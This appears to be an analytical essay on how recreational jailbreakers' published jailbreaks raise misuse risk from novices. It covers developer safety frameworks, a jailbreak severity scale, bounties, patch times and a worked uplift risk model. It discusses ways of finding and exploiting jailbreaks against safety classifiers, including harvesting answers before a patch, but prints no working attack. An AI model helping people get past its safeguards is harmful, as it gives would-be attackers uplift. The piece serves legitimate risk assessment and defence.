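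But the report doesn't estimate how many people are searching or how many of them would publish. Its conclusion could become wrong even if the number of novice actors stayed the same, for example if a new model attracted many more people who attack models for fun. Anthropic has also put less effort into offline monitoring, the later review of conversations with slower and more accurate tools, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. In 2025 it had described offline monitoring as a way to measure how often people got past its classifiers, which is one of the numbers needed to estimate spillover.

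Other large developers have equivalent documents: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The table below uses their 2025 versions and a scale that Anthropic drafted in 2026 for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

| Document | Attackers it counts | What it sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who want weapons of mass destruction | Requests for single facts that are commonly available |
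| Anthropic, February 2026 | Individuals or small groups with limited resources who need help for weeks or months | Jailbreaks that work only briefly or spoil the answers, as less concerning |
| Anthropic, draft cyber scale | People who attack computer systems, experts above all | Jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's existing tools |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training and, at a higher threshold, experts | Help that adds little to the tools of 2021 |
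| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Harm below a "severe" scale |
| Meta, February 2025 | Actors of low and moderate skill for known weapons, and skilled ones for the worst | Outcomes that people could reach without the model |

All of the frameworks sort attackers by skill and resources, much as RAND's classes do, and none treats people who attack for fun as a separate group. They account for hobbyists indirectly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lists the results of public jailbreak bounties and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases as evidence of whether safeguards work. Meta's position was different because it had released the weights of its Llama models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it not to refuse, and Meta can't fix the copies, so it hardly matters whether a hobbyist publishes a jailbreak.

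Developers also sometimes focus on different attackers in different documents. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concentrates on sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and points to state weapons programmes. These actors have the skill to get past the safeguards on their own, so the sceptic's point about ten hours applies much better to them than to novices.

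Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, revealed that its biological classifiers hadn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, a gap unrelated to jailbreaks (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access over eleven months. Anthropic concedes that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

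The gap also provides rare evidence of how a large group behaves when the filters are off. Anthropic used an AI model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62, about one for every 800 people, and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, the contractors were at work and presumably didn't know the filters were off. A crowd that learned of such a gap from a forum would probably behave much worse.

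### Grading a jailbreak's severity

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government applied export controls to it and a related model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies had called senior officials beforehand. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July (dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then published its draft scale, arguing that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is.

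The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (The letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of task does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
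- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. If a million people learn how to make a chatbot swear, the rating is still CJS-0, which seems right. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming nothing else could find it then. Every scanner detects it today, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it now would score zero.

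On the last question, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points, and one that is already public gets full marks. A hobbyist can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity score just by posting it. The total is a minimum, and graders can raise it for other reasons, for instance if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or if the developer has no quick fix.

For spillover, the scale is biased in the opposite direction from the biological reports. It gives the most points for capability gain when a jailbreak helps experts, while the spillover argument is strongest for novices. A jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into competent criminals but did not help professionals might get a modest score for capability gain. The scale also grades one jailbreak at a time, so an assessor who wants to estimate yearly risk still has to find out how often jailbreaks of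 each grade appear.

### Repair and renewed search

Attackers and developers adapt to each other. When someone finds a jailbreak and shares it, the developer notices and repairs the model. The repaired model is a new puzzle, so attackers start searching again. An assessor can therefore infer little about next month's jailbreaks from this month's count without also knowing how well the last repair worked.

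Fixing one jailbreak can also block others. Anthropic describes a method in which an AI model writes many variations on an observed attack and the developer trains a classifier on them. In the company's research, this sharply reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, dissimilar ones. The February report adds that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may also stop jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. If so, each round of the cycle should take the crowd longer than the last, at least until the developer releases a new model or redesigns its classifiers.

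Fixing weaknesses in a model's safeguards can also lead more people to attack them. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened the "safety margin", the harmless requests that it blocks to be sure of catching harmful ones, and many users complained. People whose legitimate work the classifier keeps blocking have a reason to look for a way round it and to tell colleagues. They aren't recreational adversaries, but strangers can copy a jailbreak they share as easily as one shared by somebody who attacks for fun.

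Very few measured patch times are available, and they depend on when timing starts. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. But The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers that block answers. A developer that reported only the 90 minutes would look extremely fast, even though an attacker would have had weeks to use the access.

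Automation is now changing how jailbreaks are found. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people in its biological weapons bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A developer that runs such a system can fix many flaws before launch, which would weaken the premise that crowds find universal jailbreaks. Hobbyists can automate their searches too, but they have to work through accounts that the developer can ban.

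### Flaws that players report

People who attack models for fun supply jailbreaks to the developer as well as to strangers. Anthropic says its bounty has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025, and that by February 2026 the company had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found by the bounty and outside testers. Without these people, many of the flaws would still have been there for a serious attacker to find, and the company would have had less reason to believe that universal jailbreaks are rare.

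How a player reports a flaw makes a large difference to the risk of harm. For ordinary software, security researchers have long held that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic shares this view. One reason is that thousands of organisations run their own copies of the software and need to know what to fix. But only its owner can repair a hosted chatbot, so a private report gives the owner the same information as a public post without also informing attackers.

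Publishing a jailbreak still has some advantages. It can alert other developers whose models may have the same weakness and who would never hear of a private report to one company. It can also force a slow company to act, which matters when the company itself says that repairs have taken longer than it hoped. A player could get most of both benefits by reporting the jailbreak privately to every developer whose model is vulnerable and setting a date for publication. If the developers repaired their models by that date, a novice actor would learn of the jailbreak only after the repair.

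## Putting the population into a risk estimate

A jailbreak that a hobbyist publishes adds to risk by saving time for somebody who intends harm. The ransomware calculation, which multiplies actors, attempts, success and damage, can't show this saving because it assumes every attacker has full use of the AI model from the start. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats delay as the main way safeguards hinder an attacker. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The researchers, from organisations including the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built theirs around a calculation called the uplift model.

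### The uplift model

The model covers novice actors, whom Clymer and colleagues take to have less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. An attempt is more than two weeks of work towards one kind of large-scale harm. Experts on that harm estimate four things:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the damage from each success
- *f*(*t*), the proportion of attempts that last *t* days before the person gives up
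- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds

They need three versions of the success curve: *p*₀ if no AI model is available, *p*₁ if novices have a model without safeguards, and *p*₂ if they have the model with its safeguards. The yearly risk without the model, the yearly risk with the safeguarded model, and the uplift are then:

**R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt**

**R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt**

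**U = R₂ − R₀**

The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by the proportion of novices who keep going that long. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

Nobody can observe *p*₂ directly, so the last equation derives it from *p*₁ and the evasion time:

**p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)**

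Here *r* is a number of harmful requests, *Q* is how many of them a novice makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. Without safeguards, a novice reaches a certain chance of success after *r*/*Q* days. With them, the same novice needs *E*(*r*) more days to reach the same chance, and may give up first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that half the novices give up after 30 days and the other half after 100 days.

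| | Success in 30 days | Success in 100 days | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 0.1% | $5 million |
| Model without safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | $60 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0 | 0.2% | $10 million |

The bottom row follows from the evasion time. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, and getting 90 of them answered takes 30 days of work plus 70 days of evading safeguards. Patient novices then have the same chance of success after 100 days as they would have had after 30 days without safeguards. Impatient novices get only nine days of useful work done in their month, which is too little to succeed. Safeguards reduce the uplift from $55 million a year to $5 million.

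The paper's second equation, for R₀, contains a misprint. It shows the curve for the model without safeguards (*p*₁) instead of the curve with no AI model (*p*₀) described in the text. An assessor who followed the equation as printed would subtract $60 million instead of $5 million and get an uplift of minus $50 million in the invented case.

The evasion equation can also produce a negative uplift even when it is printed correctly. If safeguards are so strong that evasion takes years, *p*₂ falls below *p*₀. That would mean novices keep struggling with the chatbot when they would do better without it. Some might, but an assessor who wants to be cautious should use whichever curve is higher.

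To measure *E*(*r*), the developer hires a red team and gives it a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of the whole project. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer lets testers continue after a bannable offence and adds time to their recorded hours instead. A separate team works out how much time to add by timing its own attempts to get back in after real bans.

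### What players do to the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but think assessors can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. People who attack for fun make this harder to do.

The curve *f*(*t*), which the paper calls "willingness to pay", treats time as something an attacker would rather not spend. That suits attackers with a practical aim. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, name lower costs, larger scale, ease of use and better evasion of defences as the reasons such people adopt AI. Only ease of use matters much to a player, who attacks for fun. Players enjoy the time they spend, so they might happily continue through 70 days of evasion that would make a novice quit.

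Players aren't working towards large-scale harm, so their attacks don't count as attempts in the risk model. This means they aren't included in *a*, and nobody has to estimate their willingness to pay. The time they spend on attacks matters because it can shorten someone else's evasion time.

The model also spreads a fixed number of attempts evenly over the year. But players arrive in bursts, as they did with Tay, and their discoveries will probably cluster after launches too. Novices may then make more of their attempts while a jailbreak is in the news. Suppose a public jailbreak works for a fifth of the year and multiplies a novice's chance of success by ten. Risk is then 2.8 times what it would be without the jailbreak if attempts are evenly spread, and 5.5 times if half of them fall in that fifth of the year.

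The attempts also aren't independent, because a shared jailbreak shortens everyone's evasion time at once. This doesn't change the expected damage, since averages add up whether or not the attempts are linked, but it makes very bad years more likely. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success while the jailbreak works and 0.1% otherwise. If each attempt happens at its own random time, the chance of two or more successes in a year is 0.9%. If all 50 happen together, either while the jailbreak works or while it doesn't, the chance is 1.9%.

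Clymer and colleagues note that the pool of people looking for ways past the safeguards grows after launch, and that some who aren't misuse actors may find and share jailbreaks, including universal ones. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, also expects the number of people trying to increase. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working throughout deployment. Testers have the same resources as a novice and may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, so the measured evasion time should fall soon after a player posts something useful.

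That deals with jailbreaks that are already public. It protects less well against new ones, because the safety case only requires each tester to be more competent than a novice actor and doesn't compare the whole team with the crowd. Paid testers also get bored, and the paper suggests bonuses and dropping the weakest performers to keep them trying. A crowd of players can keep going without either, as long as newcomers replace the people who lose interest.

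### Players, testers and patch time

In another invented example, a model has 100,000 players, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month. The developer employs 50 testers, each with a monthly chance of 1 in 500, which is a hundred times higher.

**chance that at least one player succeeds = 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 86%**

**chance that at least one tester succeeds = 1 − (1 − 1/500)^50 ≈ 10%**

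These percentages understate the difference. The players find two jailbreaks a month on average, 20 times as many as the testers, who find one every ten months. Doubling the number of players would raise their chance of finding at least one in a month only from 86% to 98%, but would double the average number they find.

A developer can use a small test to try to predict what a crowd will find. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write queries that sought dangerous information, then measured how likely each query was to get it. Most of the risk came from a few queries, so they took the ten most successful in a small sample and extended the trend to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, about six in seven misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But their simulated attackers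 didn't read each refusal and try something different, as players do, so a forecast of this kind could easily be too low for players.

Suppose that players publish half of what they find, or one jailbreak a month on average, and that the developer takes seven days to repair each one. At any given moment, a public jailbreak works unless nobody has published one in the past seven days. With publications arriving at random, the share of time when one works is:

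**1 − e^(−7/30) ≈ 21%**

This is slightly less than seven days in 30 (23%) because jailbreaks sometimes overlap. If patching takes one day, the share is about 3%.

Now suppose that a working jailbreak raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If novices start at random times and each attempt takes no time at all, the average chance is:

**79% × 0.1% + 21% × 1% ≈ 0.29%**

If patching takes a week, risk is therefore about 2.9 times what it would be with the safeguards intact, compared with 1.3 times if patching takes a day. The longer patch time more than doubles the risk, even though nobody has become more dangerous and no player has hurt anyone.

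A rate of one published jailbreak a month is much too high for the best-guarded models of 2025. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers in the nine months from May 2025 to February 2026. At one a month, the chance of nine months without any is about 1 in 8,000. The true rate could still have been as high as one every three months, which with a seven-day patch time would make the risk about 1.7 times as high. For models without such classifiers, people have already published universal jailbreaks, and a working one may be available close to 100% of the time.

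### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Risk compared with intact safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 to 5.5 times |
| Monthly chance per player | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.2 to 9.1 times |
| Share of finds published | 10% | 50% | 100% | 1.4 to 4.4 times |
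| Patch time | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 1.3 to 6.7 times |
| Novice's success with a jailbreak | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 1.2 to 11.2 times |

The calculation multiplies players, discovery, publication and patch time, so doubling any of them has the same effect. Discovery can change the result most because it varies most, and the evidence suggests that it differs greatly between models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an AI safety nonprofit's test of four leading models, which estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 each for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood everything the testers tried.

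Jailbreaks can also quickly become harder to find. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but its experts took 40 times as long to find one in one system as in another released six months earlier. If each player's chance in the example fell by a factor of 40, the crowd would find about one jailbreak every 20 months, and risk would be only 5% above its level with intact safeguards. But experts' hours and toolkit results may both be a poor guide to a beginner's chances. A few days after the leaderboard came out, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the toolkit.

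A novice's chance of completing a harmful project with a jailbreak matters at least as much as players' discovery of jailbreaks, but surveying players can't measure it. That chance depends on what the model can do and how hard the project is. It also limits the added risk, so if a jailbreak makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, risk can rise at most tenfold, however many players there are. Adding players therefore raises risk most while public jailbreaks are rare, and hardly at all once one is nearly always available.

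In SaferAI's nine models of computer crime, no single factor accounted for most of the uplift from AI. Those models follow the method of Murray and colleagues, who recommend entering each uncertain input as a range and sampling from it many times. If the monthly chance per player is equally likely to be 1 in 500,000, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 5,000, the average risk is 4.4 times as high as with intact safeguards. An assessor who used only the middle value would get 2.9 times and miss about a third of the expected risk.

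Patch time is the input that developers can most easily control and measure, but few have published figures for it. The imaginary developer in the safety case updates its models every 24 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked a reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the US government lifted its export controls 18 days after imposing them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the controls as a response to Anthropic not immediately fixing the jailbreak or disabling access. If every jailbreak stayed public and working for 18 days, risk in the example would be about five times as high. But hardly anyone could have used this technique, because for most of the 18 days Anthropic had suspended the model, which is the fastest fix available but also the most expensive.

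Some repairs may take far longer. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, reports a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak described in July still worked in December and that the company didn't answer. At the example's rate of discovery, five-month repairs would leave a public jailbreak available 99% of the time. Reports can also go unread. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long repairs take, which would replace two of the guesses in the table with data.

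### Unequal skill and related finds

Giving every player the same chance is unrealistic. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, most of the reusable attacks came from individuals working alone, and the leaderboard's testers found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If 99,900 of the players have no chance and the other 100 each have a 1 in 50 chance per month, the players still find two jailbreaks a month on average. The chance of at least one in a month is 87%, almost the same as before.

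A few dozen more experts would now raise the estimate a lot, while another 100,000 casual players would not change it. The developer could therefore reduce the risk much more by hiring experts than by discouraging ordinary users. These 100 experts are each ten times better than the paid testers, so hiring 50 of them would halve the number of public finds and cut the risk from 2.9 times to 2.0, even before the developer fixed anything they found.

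Finds are also related to one another. The leaderboard's toolkit produced hundreds of jailbreaks against the two weakest models by recombining a smaller set of known building blocks, and people who read the same forums presumably do the same. Suppose players still find two jailbreaks a month on average, but in groups of four that share a weakness, with a new group every two months. The chance of at least one find in a given month drops from 86% to 39%. If the developer can repair a whole group in seven days, a working public jailbreak exists only about 10% of the time, and risk is 1.9 times as high.

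That depends on the repair covering the shared weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If a developer blocked only the exact wording somebody posted, the other jailbreaks in the class would still work, and the seven days would mean very little.

### Long projects and saved answers

So far the example has treated a novice's attempt as instantaneous. A real project might take 100 days, during which public jailbreaks start and stop working. Few projects are likely to gain the same chance of success from every day of access. For one that did, the project's length would make no difference, since a novice has access for 21% of the project on average and would get 21% of the benefit.

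Suppose instead that the novice needs access on at least 50 of the 100 days, because each stage raises new questions. With one public jailbreak a month and a seven-day patch time, the novice has at most about a 3% chance of getting that much access, and risk would be less than 1.3 times as high. Short openings hardly help a project like this, which is why Clymer and colleagues can allow their developer up to a month to respond.

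Saved answers, by contrast, raise the risk, because a novice who can ask everything in one sitting and keep the replies needs only one opening at any point in the project. The chance that at least one occurs is about 97%, and risk would be up to 9.7 times as high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that bad actors could collect information this way before a patch arrives.

The uplift model excludes harvesting because it assumes that novices can make a fixed number of useful requests per day and get no meaningful benefit from extra ones. In the worked safety case, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so the evaluation reruns the repair process after every third answer a tester obtains. The limit is reasonable only if later questions depend on earlier results. Changing that judgement alone moves the result in the example from under 1.3 times to almost 10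 times, a larger change than any plausible error in the number of players would produce.

A public jailbreak helps only people who notice it and bother to use it. If one novice in five did, it would multiply risk in the original example by about 1.4 instead of 2.9. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give a reason not to assume that criminals adopt whatever is available. ChatGPT made fluent phishing emails easy to produce, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, perhaps because writing the emails was never the hard part.

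### Three ways to build players into the model

An assessor could add players as a separate class of actor, change the novice's evasion time, or assume that a jailbreak is always public. These options produce very different risk estimates for the invented case with ten attempts a year. The table is based on the assumption that each novice has a working public jailbreak either for the whole project or not at all, and that one is available 21% of the time.

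| Design | Yearly uplift | What the assessor has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players as a separate class, with no link to novices | $5 million | How many players there are and what damage they do themselves | Misses spillover |
| A changed evasion time | $15 million | How often a public jailbreak works | Reacts late when the crowd changes |
| Jailbreaks always public | $55 million | What novices could do without safeguards | Gives the safeguards no credit |

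A separate class fits easily into the method of Murray and colleagues, who divide risks into scenarios by actor, target and type of attack. It works well for harm that players cause themselves. If each of 100,000 players produced one output a year that cost somebody $50, the class would add $5 million, as much as the novices' uplift. It gives the wrong answer for spillover, because most players do no damage themselves and the model would count their contribution as zero. To fix this, the assessor has to estimate a second number for the class, published jailbreaks per month, and feed it into the novices' part of the model. That estimate depends on several of the least certain figures in the subject, including the share of skilled players who publish.

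Changing the evasion time avoids most of that, because the assessor only needs to know how long a novice would take to get a jailbreak and use it, not who found it or why. A red team that searches forums and markets can measure this directly. But the measurement describes only today's crowd, so it doesn't account for upcoming changes, such as a launch next month that will attract ten times as many players or the end of a bounty that has kept experts quiet.

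Averaging the evasion time can also understate the risk. In the invented case, evasion takes 70 days when no jailbreak is public and almost none when one is, so the average is about 55 days. Using 55 days in the equation gives an uplift of about $8 million (if success rises steadily between day 30 and day 100), roughly half the correct figure. No novice actually loses 55 days, and most of the added risk comes from the fifth who lose almost no time. The assessor should therefore run the model separately for each situation and then combine the results.

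The worst-case design is the simplest, and SaferAI's models in effect use it for computer crime. It is sensible for models whose jailbreaks are already widely known. For a well-guarded model it can greatly overstate the risk, and Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations will end up "crying wolf". The result is also the same whether a patch takes one day or one year, so it gives the developer no reason to patch quickly.

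The paper's own version is more useful because it includes time. It simulates a deployment in which novices begin projects on random dates, the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day, and the success rate of projects is tracked from then on. In the paper's example, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that could repair the model or restrict access within one month would stay below it. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't bring more attempts or bring them sooner, which is doubtful for anything that spreads through a crowd. The result also offers no reassurance about harm that takes only days, a problem the paper leaves open.

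For spillover into long projects, the changed evasion time is the best basis for the main estimate because a developer can measure it without knowing how many players there are. It is worth adding a separate class for players before a launch, when their population is about to change and past measurements are least useful. If one session with a jailbroken model could be enough to cause the harm, the assessor should assume the jailbreak is public.
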